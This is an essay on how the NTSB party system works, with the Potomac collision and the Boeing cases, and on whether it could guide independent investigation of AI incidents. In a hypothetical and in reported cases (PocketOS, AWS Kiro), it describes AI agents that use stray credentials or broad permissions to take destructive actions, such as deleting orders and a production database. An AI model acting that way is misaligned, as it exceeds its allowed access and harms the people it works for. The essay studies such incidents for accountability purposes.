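# The NTSB party system as a model for independent investigation of AI incidents

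## Accident investigation, blame and AI misconduct

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the United States agency that investigates transport accidents, gets help from the companies that built or ran the aircraft, trains, ships and pipelines involved. It calls its rules for this the party system. The system is relevant to investigating why an AI did something harmful that nobody asked for, because in both cases the company with the most to lose from an inquiry tends to hold most of the evidence. Whether the rules would work for AI depends first on what kind of inquiry they serve.

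### Finding causes and finding fault

A safety investigation tries to find out why something went wrong and prevent it from happening again, without deciding who should pay or be punished. In civil aviation, prevention is the sole aim of an accident investigation under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international flight, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains. Countries may still hold proceedings about blame, but must keep them separate from the safety investigation, according to the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation. The American rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 49.831.4 Nature of investigation*, describes NTSB investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties" that do not determine anyone's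 rights, liabilities or blame.

Suppose an airliner crashes because a mechanic fitted a part backwards. A prosecutor asks whether somebody committed a crime, and needs proof against a particular defendant. The families' lawyers want to know who owes damages. Each side in the lawsuit gathers the evidence that helps it, and the two may settle before anyone has established why the part was fitted backwards. A regulator bringing an enforcement case looks for a broken rule, so a firm that followed a bad rule has little to fear. The airline's own review may well be the quickest, because its staff know the hangar, but its managers choose how far the review goes and who reads it. A safety investigator can examine any possible cause, including the mechanic's shift pattern, the shape of the part that allowed the mistake, the manual, and the regulator's approval of the manual.

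Several of these inquiries often run at once. Under the statute in OpenJurist's *49 USC 1131*, other federal agencies keep their own power to investigate an accident and question witnesses, and they and the NTSB must share what they learn. The inquiries are therefore kept separate mainly by a limit on what a court may hear, rather than by secrecy between agencies. A provision published on govinfo, the US government's document site, bars the use of any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil action for damages over the accident. Courts enforce this rule. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes how, in *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, a federal court in Washington State struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

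Federal rules, in eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, limit the ban on courtroom use to the "Board accident report". This report contains the board's determinations, including the probable cause, which is the board's formal finding of why the accident happened. Factual reports are a separate category. Anyone who joins an investigation on a company's behalf signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, and so acknowledges that facts gathered in the investigation may later be used in litigation. A company that cooperates can therefore still face those facts in court, although the board's conclusions are excluded.

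### The NTSB

Congress first made the Department of Commerce responsible for investigating air accidents in 1926, and the Civil Aeronautics Board took over in 1940. In 1967 Congress created the NTSB inside the new Department of Transportation to cover every mode of transport. But the department regulated and partly operated the system whose faults an accident might expose. Congress moved the board out in 1974, reasoning that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other agency, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. The board became fully independent on April 1, 1975, the date that the NTSB's *We Are All Safer* (2005) commemorates.

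The NTSB is small for its workload. According to its *The Party System*, about 400 employees handle some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 500 accidents in other modes of transport. Its board has five seats, and Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, reported in August that one more departure would leave only three members unless a new member arrived by October 2.

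NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, demand and copy records, question anyone with relevant knowledge, and obtain subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. The board cannot write safety rules or fine a company for running an unsafe operation. Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?* says without qualification that the board cannot regulate or fine. That is right about safety failings, but the current investigation rules, listed in Counsel Stack's *Investigation Procedures*, include a section on civil penalties.

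The board's main product is the safety recommendation. By August 2024 it had issued more than 15,500 of them, and recipients had carried out the recommended action in 82 percent of the 12,700 or so that the board had closed. That rate is impressive for a body that cannot compel action, but it excludes recommendations that remain open. In aviation, the power to compel belongs to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), the NTSB usually investigates and the FAA then issues rules that companies must follow. This process can stall. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board made 33 recommendations to the FAA. In September 2026 it judged the FAA's responses to 11 of them "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third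 of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). Among other things, the FAA had not agreed to mandate ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are.

Under the party system, the NTSB admits a company to the fact-finding as a "party" because the company's technical staff have knowledge the board needs. In return, the company must withhold nothing relevant, follow the direction of the NTSB official in charge, and leave public statements about the investigation to the board.

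### AI misconduct and its rival diagnoses

AI misconduct means harmful or forbidden action by an AI system that nobody instructed it to take, whatever the cause. The term does not imply that the system has a will or motive. The problem is most serious with agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, because an agent can delete a database rather than just give bad advice about it, as a chatbot might.

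In a hypothetical case, a chain of garden centres sets an AI agent to tidy its stock records overnight. The agent runs into a locked table, opens it with an administrator's password it finds in an old script, and deletes 4,000 live customer orders that look like duplicates. Nobody told it to use the password or touch live orders. The chain is the deployer, the organisation that put the model to work, and the company that trained the model is the developer.

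The developer may blame the instructions, which read "finish before opening time and don't stop to ask". The chain may reply that no competent assistant uses a password it happens to come across, so the model must be defective. Both could be right. Both may also prefer to say "the AI went rogue" rather than disclose their own managers' decisions. A manager at the chain may have switched off human approval for deletions because it slowed the work down, and a manager at the developer may have released the model knowing that it sometimes used stray passwords in tests.

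These explanations compete in a lawsuit, because any share of the fault that one company avoids may fall on another. A safety investigation can find that the instruction, the model's tendency, the stray password and the missing approval step were all causes, each with its own fix.

Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. By Crane's account, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Within about nine seconds the production database was gone, and its backups seemed to be gone too. Crane blamed both the agent and Railway, whose interface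 had not asked for confirmation. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, referred to a "rogue customer AI" to which someone had given a token (a digital key) with full permissions. But Cooper also said that the agent had called an old endpoint that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions, and that Railway had since patched it. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper hearing from Crane.

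The two men largely agree about the events but disagree about which to put first. An investigator would want to know how a token with full permissions came within reach of an agent doing test work, why the old endpoint had stayed in service, and what in the model made deletion a likely response to a credential error. Crane asked the agent about the deletion, and it answered that it had guessed and had not verified. That answer is weak evidence because it is another output of the same model, produced after the event, and may not match whatever produced the deletion.

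Companies sometimes have an incentive to blame a person rather than the machine. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes, and a 13-hour outage followed. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says that four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times the agent had determined that it should "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon rejected that account and attributed the outage to user error, saying that misconfigured access controls were the cause and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It also said that the event was "extremely limited" and affected a single service in one region. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, so blaming an employee does less damage to its business than blaming the agent. Both explanations leave out management's role. Amazon's leadership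 had set a target of 80 percent weekly use of Kiro, and a senior employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable". The company made peer review mandatory for access to production systems only afterwards.

None of this proves Amazon wrong, but outsiders cannot check its account. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but never shared it publicly. The following March, before a meeting about a separate series of outages, an internal document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and somebody then deleted the reference, according to CNBC reporting cited by Fortune (2026). Amazon maintained that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. There may have been a good reason for the deletion, but people outside the company have no way to find out.

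When challenged over harm involving AI, companies and public bodies have blamed the system itself, the customers who deployed it, and the people who acted on its output. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) examines 43 disputes in which affected people made demands of those who build or use AI. Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misled a customer, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that the employers using it were responsible for any discrimination, but a court rejected the argument. After a false facial-recognition match led to a wrongful accusation, Detroit's police chief blamed poor investigative work. The paper accepts that blaming the human operator is sometimes fair. Because it covers disputes that had become public, it shows what organisations say under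 pressure but not how often they say it.

Liability law can give companies a reason to offer one excuse rather than another. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors reassign fault from generative AI systems, proposes holding a company liable for its AI agent just as it is for a human employee doing the same task. An employer generally cannot escape liability because the employee acted autonomously, and under this rule a company could not use its software's autonomy as an excuse either. The rule would settle who pays, but it would not explain why the agent used the password.

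The public record does not make up for what companies keep to themselves either. The AI Incident Database, which was inspired by aviation's accident records, has no investigators and relies mostly on press reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 of its incidents and found 48 with a tagged response. Since the editors began to collect responses from developers and deployers in 2023, only 5.8 percent of new incidents have had one. Most AI incidents leave no detailed public record, but Richards and colleagues point to an exception, the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Official investigators published detailed reports on it because it was a transport accident, and a researcher later used those and other accounts to identify 24 separate sources of risk, both organisational and technical.

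### What an investigation needs

Four requirements will serve for comparing the NTSB with other bodies and with what exists for AI: access, expertise, confidentiality and independence.

Access is the power to obtain evidence, even when its holder would rather withhold it. In the garden-centre case, investigators would need the transcript, which records the agent's inputs, outputs, tool use and, if the company keeps it, written reasoning. They would also need the exact version of the model, the permissions in force that night, and the messages in which managers set those permissions.

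Investigators need expertise to interpret this evidence. A transcript may be easy to read, but explaining why a model tends to use passwords it happens to find takes people who know how its developer trained and tested it, and most of them work for the developer.

Confidentiality covers who may see the evidence, who may publish it, and who may use it in court. Some evidence will be protected material, which the law bars investigators from publishing or others from using in a lawsuit. Too little protection gives companies a reason to say as little as they can, but too much prevents outsiders from testing the findings.

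An investigation is independent if the people who reach its conclusions do not answer to anyone whose conduct is in question. A company's own review does not meet this standard, however honest its staff are. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab where employees report incidents over an internal chat platform and staff decide how intensively to investigate each one. By the lab's own account, nobody has evaluated whether its follow-up investigations catch the behaviour of misaligned models, which have aims their developers did not intend. A regulator can also lack independence if its own rules helped to cause the harm. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues from aviation that operators tend to suppress incident reports, or regulators to politicise them, unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate institutions.

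The NTSB meets these requirements in investigations where the participants broadly want the same thing. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, said its investigations are collaborative because "nobody wants a plane to crash", and asked whether anyone could say that of cyberattacks, SC Magazine reported. AI misconduct looks more like a plane crash in this respect, since neither the garden-centre chain nor the developer wanted the orders deleted. But the engineers best able to explain the deletion work for a company with a stake in the explanation, so an investigator who relies on them gains expertise but may lose some independence.

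## How the NTSB's party system works

In January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The NTSB finished its investigation almost exactly a year later and named failings by two parties to the investigation, the FAA and the Army, among the causes.

Only a small minority of cases go through the full procedure, with a public hearing and a vote by the board's members. The NTSB had 416 employees at the end of September 2025, down from a high of 445 the fiscal year before, and expected more to leave, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The agency responds to more than 1,300 new accidents and incidents in the United States each year, well below its older estimate, and helps with about 450 abroad. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*,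 staff travelled to the scene for 242 domestic investigations in 2025. Of the 1,436 reports completed, the board's members adopted 18 themselves and delegated the rest.

### Who may be a party

For a major accident, the NTSB sends a "Go Team" of its own specialists to the scene. They begin with an organisational meeting, where the NTSB's investigator-in-charge, who directs the investigation, names the parties and vets their representatives. Everyone present must state an affiliation and sign a roster. Under the NTSB's guidance for parties, journalists and people who manage lawsuits or insurance claims may not take part. Company executives are generally excluded too, unless they have technical knowledge that a group needs.

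The NTSB's investigation rules are in Part 831 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under section 831.11, an organisation can be a party only if its employees, activities or products played some part in the accident and it can supply qualified technical people. Meeting both conditions does not entitle it to take part. The investigator-in-charge decides, and the board describes participation as a privilege.

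The NTSB's web page on the case, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, lists the eleven parties the board announced on February 10, 2025. They were PSA Airlines; the manufacturers GE Aerospace, Sikorsky and Collins Aerospace; the FAA, the Army and the local airports authority; and four unions, for air traffic controllers, pilots, flight attendants and machinists. MHI RJ, the company behind the jet, took part as a technical adviser to Canada's Transportation Safety Board rather than as a party, because international rules give a place in the investigation to the country where an aircraft was designed or built.

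Unions take part because of what their members know. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026), written for the Air Line Pilots Association, reports that the union supplied the experience of working pilots, especially to the groups studying operations and human performance. A union also has different interests from an employer. It has good reason to look for faults in an airline's training, while the airline may be more inclined to see pilot error. The rules do not require this balance, but it probably helps, because one company's reading of the evidence is less likely to go unchallenged.

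By law, the FAA is automatically a party to every aviation investigation, as the Coast Guard is to every marine one, so that the government can carry out its own safety duties. In the Potomac case, the FAA had laid out the helicopter route and run the control tower, so it was a party to an investigation of its own work. The FAA has the same rights and limits as other parties, but it may also keep collecting data for enforcement during the investigation. A company engineer who explains a mistake to a group that includes an FAA member may therefore be explaining it to the regulator.

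A party's representative may not hold a legal position or also represent claimants or insurers. The board almost never allows outside consultants, because it wants people who know their own organisation's equipment and procedures. Where practicable, a representative should not have been directly involved in the accident. These exclusions let the board put technical questions to engineers without a lawyer shaping the answers. They also benefit the company by keeping lawyers who are preparing to sue it out of the investigation.

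Anyone the NTSB interviews may bring one representative, who can be an attorney. The representative may support and advise the witness but may not add to the testimony or argue on behalf of the witness's employer, and the investigator can remove a representative who does either. Victims' families cannot be parties, but since 2018 the board has been required, as far as possible, to give them information about its process and products before it tells the media.

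### What a party promises

Every representative signs the one-page Certification of Party Representative, except those from federal agencies, who must still follow its terms. Signatories promise to withhold nothing and to follow the NTSB's directions, and they certify that they are there to assist the safety investigation, not to prepare for litigation.

The form also contains a waiver of privilege. Once the investigator-in-charge lifts the restrictions on releasing information, neither the representative nor the company may claim privilege in a civil suit over the accident for anything they received by taking part in the investigation. Without the waiver, a company could use its place in the investigation to collect evidence and then withhold it from the people suing the company.

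Section 831.11 also requires a company that reviews its own procedures because of the accident to tell the investigator-in-charge what kind of review it is conducting, and then to hand over the findings. If the findings include legally privileged material, the company must identify it, and the NTSB decides whether the material is relevant and whether the investigation requires its publication. The board can then use work that it could not easily repeat. The company can start fixing problems at once instead of waiting a year for the official report, but it must share its findings even if they are embarrassing.

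In return, a party learns early what went wrong. According to the NTSB's guidance, a secondary purpose of the system is to give officials whose products or services were involved the information they need to take corrective action quickly. If a group finds a cracked valve in its first week, the valve's maker can warn other operators once the investigator-in-charge approves the wording. A manufacturer outside the investigation might have to wait for a public announcement.

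A party that withholds information, ignores instructions or disrupts the work can lose its party status. Boeing and Tesla have both tested the NTSB's willingness to use that sanction. The NTSB can also impose fines for breaches of a few listed sections of its statute. The maximum fine rises with inflation, but in the October 2022 edition of the rules it was $1,850, an insignificant sum for an aircraft manufacturer.

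### Powers that do not depend on cooperation

The board has legal powers to back up the parties' promise to withhold nothing. Its investigators can enter a site, copy records and issue subpoenas, and section 831.9 also lets them take possession of wreckage and put witnesses under oath. They can copy correspondence regardless of its date, and their subpoenas extend to medical records and personal electronic devices. These powers apply whether or not a person or company is a party, so a company that declined to take part would still have to produce its files, and it would lose its view of the investigation.

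Other rules protect the evidence before investigators arrive. The aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage, the recorders and the maintenance records, and must keep every internal document about the accident until the board permits otherwise. Nobody may move the wreckage except to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage to it. The NTSB's investigation also has priority over those of other federal agencies, except when a crime is suspected, and the NTSB has the first right to examine the evidence and interview witnesses.

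The board alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it. Some tests destroy the evidence, so if a company ran one in private, others might be unable to check the result. The rule also gives each party some protection, because no rival party can set the terms of a test.

The board can do much of this technical work itself. In 2025 its staff completed 529 readouts of vehicle recorders and other electronic devices and 210 materials laboratory reports. For the Potomac collision, they reconstructed what each pilot could have seen from the cockpit, flew observation flights at night, and simulated the warnings that better equipment would have given. The NTSB relies on parties for knowledge of particular products and organisations, but it has enough expertise to question them closely.

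### Inside the groups

The NTSB divides the work among groups, each covering one aspect of the accident. The Potomac investigation had 13, including groups for aircraft systems, air traffic control, operations and human performance. An NTSB investigator, called the group chairman, leads each group. A party gets a member only in the groups where its expertise is needed, so an engine maker would not automatically have a seat in the air traffic control group.

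Members must immediately give the group chairman any information they obtain, and the chairman passes it to the investigator-in-charge. Members may share it with their own party's coordinator only after the chairman knows it. At the scene, the investigator-in-charge typically ends each working day with a progress meeting, where the groups compare findings and decide what to look into next.

Each group then writes up its evidence as "field notes", which every member signs before leaving the scene. A member who cannot settle a dispute over a passage with the others signs anyway and writes the objection into the notes. The chairman later turns the notes into a factual report and sends the draft to the members for comment. The chairman is responsible for this report and no longer needs the group's agreement, but a member who still thinks the report is wrong or incomplete can raise the issue at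 a formal technical review meeting.

This procedure gives a company several chances to correct errors about its product before they enter the public record. It also gives the board facts that people with opposing interests have checked and signed, which makes those facts harder to dispute later.

The final report, the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), contains material from organisations that the board criticised. It includes an Army diagram of the tubes and sensors that feed air pressure to the Black Hawk's altimeters, and the board found that the Army had failed to make pilots aware of how far those altimeters could be off. It also includes an FAA map of how often helicopters on two routes encountered aeroplanes arriving at or leaving the airport from January 2018 to February 2025. The board found that the FAA had failed to review the available data regularly. At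 least in this case, parties supplied evidence that counted against them. But both were public agencies, with less commercial reason to withhold evidence than a manufacturer whose sales are at risk.

### Who may speak

Under Section 831.13, parties must promptly give the NTSB whatever they obtain in the investigation, and may not release any of it before the board does, unless the investigator-in-charge approves. The official spokesperson at the scene is a board member, as J. Todd Inman was after the Potomac collision. A party is not free to comment on something just because the spokesperson has announced it.

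As an exception for safety, the rule lets a party pass information to people in its own organisation who need it to deal with a hazard, but the party must tell the investigator-in-charge about any resulting improvement before making it. The guidance to parties is stricter, and says they should get permission before sharing information with anyone not taking part in the investigation. Limits on sharing facts within a company normally end when the fact-finding does. A party may not comment publicly on possible findings, including the probable cause, until the board adopts its final report.

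The board does this for credibility, so that the public hears one account, from the agency that has no stake in the outcome. This also gives a company some protection, because another party cannot use what it learned in a group to brief reporters against it. But the company must also stay silent for a long time. PSA Airlines could not publicly argue its view of the collision for a year, even if it thought the coverage was unfair.

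### From facts to a finding

After the work at the scene, the NTSB may hold a public hearing and question witnesses. In the summer of 2025, its hearing on the Potomac collision lasted about 33 hours over three days, with the Army, the FAA and PSA Airlines among the parties represented, the broadcaster KTVZ reported. The testimony went into the public docket, the board's published file of evidence on an accident, which in this case exceeded 19,000 pages. The docket also includes the groups' factual reports, so outsiders can check much of the evidence themselves.

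The parties participate directly only in fact-finding. NTSB staff do the analysis and write the final report without them. Other federal agencies, including the FAA, which is a party by right, also may not help determine the probable cause.

Under section 831.14, a party may submit its own proposed findings, probable cause and safety recommendations in writing, by a date that the investigator-in-charge sets. Under the guidance, the party should send copies to all the other parties, and the NTSB places these submissions in the docket. A company can therefore make its full case on the record, and the board learns the best objections to its likely conclusions while it still has time to answer them. Anyone can later compare what a company asked for with what the board decided, which they could not do if the company had tried to steer the findings in private conversation.

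The members then debate the final report at a public meeting. Staff present their work. Parties and families may watch but may not interact with the board. At the January 27, 2026, meeting on the Potomac collision, the members adopted a report with 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

The NTSB's probable cause extended beyond the last human error, whether by the helicopter crew or the controller. It first named the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review it regularly, and failed to act on earlier recommendations about the risk of a collision. It also listed the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower team's workload, and the Army's failure over the altimeters. Francis reported that the crew had probably been reading an altitude about 100 feet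 lower than their true one, and so believed they were below the route's limit.

Parties keep some influence even though they are excluded from the analysis. They help choose what a group measures and explain what the measurements mean, which affects what the staff can conclude later. The RAND Corporation examined the staff's dependence on parties in a review of the board. Still, a company that wants to skew the result has to do it through notes that its opponents also sign, or through a submission that anyone can read.

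### What stays confidential and what reaches court

Companies often have to give the NTSB information that competitors would like to see. Under section 831.6, a company that considers something a trade secret or confidential commercial information must mark every page that contains it. The board may still publish the material if necessary to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause, but it must first give the company at least ten days' notice and a chance to comment. It may also share one party's confidential information with the other parties during the investigation, while protecting it as far as possible. The board can therefore see secret material early and decide later how much to publish.

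Section 1114 of Title 49 of the United States Code gives cockpit recordings stronger protection. To give crews some privacy, the board may not publish the audio, but it publishes the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. The Potomac report includes a transcript that combines the cockpit recordings from both aircraft with the air traffic control channels. Party members who work with the recorders must sign additional documents.

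Another protection covers safety data that a company volunteers outside any particular investigation, such as reports of minor faults across its fleet. The NTSB will not disclose this information if it is unrelated to the board's use of its investigative powers and if disclosure might discourage others from volunteering similar information. When the board uses such data in its published work, it removes identifying details. The protection does not cover information that bears on an actual accident.

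Section 1154(b) of Title 49 bans the use of the board's accident report in damages suits, even though the report is public. In a suit over the Potomac collision, a family's lawyer could not rely on the board's finding that the Army had failed to prepare its pilots for altimeter error, but could use the altimeter measurements in the factual reports and hire an expert to draw an independent conclusion from them.

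A company that cooperates is therefore not helping to write an official conclusion that its opponents can read out in court. The board can also write frankly about causes without turning each investigation into preparation for a damages suit. But the docket probably helps anyone planning to sue. The protection would help companies more if it also covered the facts, but injured people would then have to prove their cases without some of the best evidence.

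### Recommendations that the FAA can refuse

The board ends an investigation by making recommendations, which their recipients don't have to follow. Of the 50 from the Potomac investigation, 33 went to the FAA and eight to the Army. In a statement attached to the report, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the recommendations are voluntary and are "simply words on a page" unless people act on them.

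The board's advice can lead to quick action. In March 2025, less than two months after the collision, the board urgently recommended that the FAA close part of the helicopter route whenever aircraft were using the nearby runway, and find an alternative route. The Secretary of Transportation acted immediately, according to the NTSB's annual report. Across all modes of transport in 2025, the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptably resolved and 12 as unacceptably resolved.

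The more expensive proposals have done worse. In September 2026, the board labeled 11 of the FAA's responses "unacceptable", a term it uses when an agency disagrees, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem, or takes too long, Shepardson reported. So the label does not always mean that the agency refused, and the FAA had done some of what the board wanted. It told the board that it had reviewed helicopter routes in four cities, was reviewing them in six major ones, and had issued a directive to keep planes and helicopters apart.

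The main dispute is over the cockpit traffic equipment, ADS-B In. Homendy said that it could have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The board had recommended it several times over two decades, including after a 2019 collision near Ketchikan, Alaska, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. The board found that the FAA's failure to carry out those recommendations contributed to the 67 deaths. The FAA had been a party to the investigation throughout and had all the evidence. Eight months after the final report, it had not said whether it would write a rule requiring the equipment.

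Congress can turn a recommendation into law, but that has also proved slow. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, a bill to require ADS-B In. In February 2026 the House fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority needed to pass it under a fast-track procedure. The House passed a rival bill by 396 to 10 in April, and in mid-September Homendy and some of the victims' families were preparing to ask Congress again. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, had said in July that his agency could go ahead on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

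## Parties that withheld evidence or argued in public: Boeing and Tesla

Unlike the FAA, which can reject the board's recommendations without breaking any promise, a company that joins an investigation promises to disclose information to the board and stay silent in public. Boeing broke the first promise during the investigation of TWA Flight 800 by not handing over a study, though it says it did not mean to. Tesla broke the second in 2018, and Boeing did so in 2024. The NTSB punished both companies within days of their public statements, but it did not receive Boeing's study for almost three years, and heard of it only because the Air Force put it on a meeting agenda.

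### The study in Boeing's files

TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. The investigation came to focus on the centre wing fuel tank, where a mixture of fuel vapour and air ignited, according to the probable cause reproduced in FAA (2022). One contributing factor was that Boeing had put heat sources under the tank with no way to limit the heat that reached it. The board therefore needed to know what Boeing knew about hot fuel tanks.

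Boeing was a party, and engineers from its Commercial Airplane Group worked with the NTSB full time. The board asked the company to search its records for anything about heating in these tanks. The group answered that Boeing had no data from tests of heat build-up in the 747's centre tank, according to *Transportation Safety* (1999), a letter to the Senate from Congress's investigative agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO). Early on, Boeing officials also told the board that the tank's temperature could not rise above a certain level. They backed away from that claim only after tests by the company and the board failed to support it.

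Boeing had studied overheating centre tanks in 1980, when the Air Force hired its Military Group to find out why they were occurring in the E-4B, the military version of the 747. The study concluded that air-conditioning wiring that ran through the tank could, in some circumstances, create a safety problem. It recommended precautions such as flying with the centre tank empty, but did not propose changing the aircraft. News On 6's *Investigators Looking Into Allegations Against Boeing* (1999), drawing on the Washington Post, describes a four-volume report on whether heat from the air-conditioning bay could fill the tank with flammable vapour, which was much the same question the TWA investigators were working on.

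A librarian at a Boeing site in Oklahoma found the study in December 1997 while clearing out old material. The Military Group decided it belonged to the Air Force and sent it there. The Commercial Airplane Group and the NTSB told GAO they first heard of it in March 1999, at an Air Force meeting about the E-4B's tanks. The NTSB then asked for the whole study and received a summary. The Air Force supplied the rest in June 1999, after a Senate subcommittee intervened.

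Boeing's commercial officials admitted that they should have found the study in 1996, and blamed human error for an incomplete search. "It was a question of finding it," said the company's chairman, Phil Condit, in a statement from Boeing (1999). The statement opens with the claim that congressional investigators had cleared the company of intentionally withholding the study. This claim goes a little further than the GAO letter, which includes the officials' denials but contains no finding about intent. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked for the inquiry, said the investigators had found no evidence of a conspiracy.

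Even if nobody acted in bad faith, a poor search in 1996 does not explain the 15 months after the librarian's discovery, when one part of Boeing knew about the study while another was helping to investigate a fuel-tank explosion. A large company can evidently break its promise to withhold nothing without anyone lying, because the engineers who sign the form may not know what information another division has.

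The effect of the delay is hard to measure. The NTSB's chairman and its director of aviation safety told GAO that having the study in 1996 would have saved valuable time and resources. But the board had issued recommendations about heat in 747 tanks without it by December 1996, five months after the crash. For TWA 800, the delay therefore seems to have led to extra testing more than a missed finding. The two officials also thought that if the board had had the study after the centre tank of a Boeing 737 exploded at Manila airport in 1990, it might have made its fuel-tank recommendations sooner, perhaps years before TWA 800. That is speculative, and the 737 is a different type of aircraft.

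Boeing argued that the study had little bearing on the 747. Its spokesman told CBS News that the E-4B has four air-conditioning units while the airliner has three, often runs them for long periods on the ground, and burns a different fuel. These are reasonable points, but the board could have weighed them itself. Boeing's commercial officials conceded to GAO that the study would at least have given investigators some initial data.

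### Whether parties keep each other honest

Defenders of the party system say the rivalry between parties makes up for each one's self-interest. Norman Mineta, who oversaw the NTSB for years as chairman of the House aviation subcommittee, told Salon (*Crash course in ethics*, 1999) that for every force steering an investigation one way, others push the opposite way. He could not recall any party that had been found to withhold information.

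The TWA case shows a gap in this argument. An airline or a pilots' union can dispute Boeing's reading of a test, but it cannot easily notice a missing document, because it does not know what is in Boeing's archives. Its interests may also coincide with Boeing's. After a United Airlines 737 crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991, killing 25 people, parts of its rudder system went missing for months while Boeing and United were examining it, then turned up at a United facility. The NTSB accepted that as an honest mistake. The two companies then found another 737 with rudder trouble and did not tell the board until they had had a chance to run their own tests, and the board publicly criticised them.

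The 737's rudder also provided the best evidence in favor of the party system. Boeing found in its own tests that the rudder could jam and took the result to the NTSB. The redesign and refit cost well over $100 million. Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, cited this as proof that the system worked. Terry O'Reilly, a lawyer for some of the TWA families, credited Boeing with honesty but told Salon that the public should not have to depend on a defendant's good faith. He pointed out that the board could use its subpoena power, which it rarely did. Subpoenas would have been of limited help in the TWA case, however, because the board had already asked for the right records and Boeing's commercial staff might well have searched no better if compelled to.

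Salon asked Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator who had led groups of party members, whether he had met deliberate delays, shadings or misleading statements from them. He replied, "All the time." Herlihy was in private practice by then, and this is one person's recollection. But it suggests that there are more cases than the documented ones, since shaded answers seldom leave evidence.

### The RAND review

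The NTSB had commissioned an outside review of the party system from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, before the fuel-tank study came out, though RAND published the review a few months after the study. In *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, a July 1998 speech to aviation lawyers, Hall (1998) said he had asked for the review because a run of complicated accidents and an aggressive press had put the system under stress. He was also under pressure from some parties that wanted a say in the board's analysis, an idea that a commission chaired by Mineta had endorsed, and from families and their lawyers, who thought the parties already had too much influence.

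RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000), the master volume of its review of the NTSB, was the most comprehensive study of the agency in its 30-year history. The review cost $400,000, according to Salon. The project's director, Cindy Lebow, gave Congress some of the figures in May 1999, before the report was published. NTSB staff worked 52 hours a week, against an industry average of 42. Of the agency's most experienced employees, 40 percent reported getting no training, and RAND judged the pay uncompetitive.

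These figures matter for the party system because investigators have to judge whether a company's answer is complete. Tired staff with out-of-date knowledge will find that harder and rely more on the company. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the arrangement with parties worked well in most circumstances, despite inherent conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation or seem to. They thought the NTSB's lack of training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened its ability to lead.

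RAND also found that concern about the party system had grown as lawsuits involved more money and the board's findings became more important to them. The ban on using the board's report in court does little about this, because it does not cover the facts. Herlihy claimed that party members prepared for litigation while they served and gained an advantage from what they learned. O'Reilly wanted experts hired by the families to take part too. Lebow opposed this, partly because she expected lawyers to rush to sign up clients.

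The review's main proposal was to bring in experts with no stake in the result. RAND wanted the NTSB to survey government laboratories, universities and independent companies, sign agreements with them, and make their experts an integral part of the party process. Flight International reported that RAND called the agency "insular" for not already using such people. RAND also recommended better training, about 12 percent more staff than in 1999, and letting board members request technical peer review of a final report. It agreed with Hall about Mineta's idea, saying that letting parties into the analysis, beyond their written submissions, would "amplify concerns over potential or perceived conflicts of interest". A board member quoted that passage to the Senate (Senate Commerce Committee, *Nominations of John J. Goglia for Reappointment, and Carol J. Carmody*, 2002).

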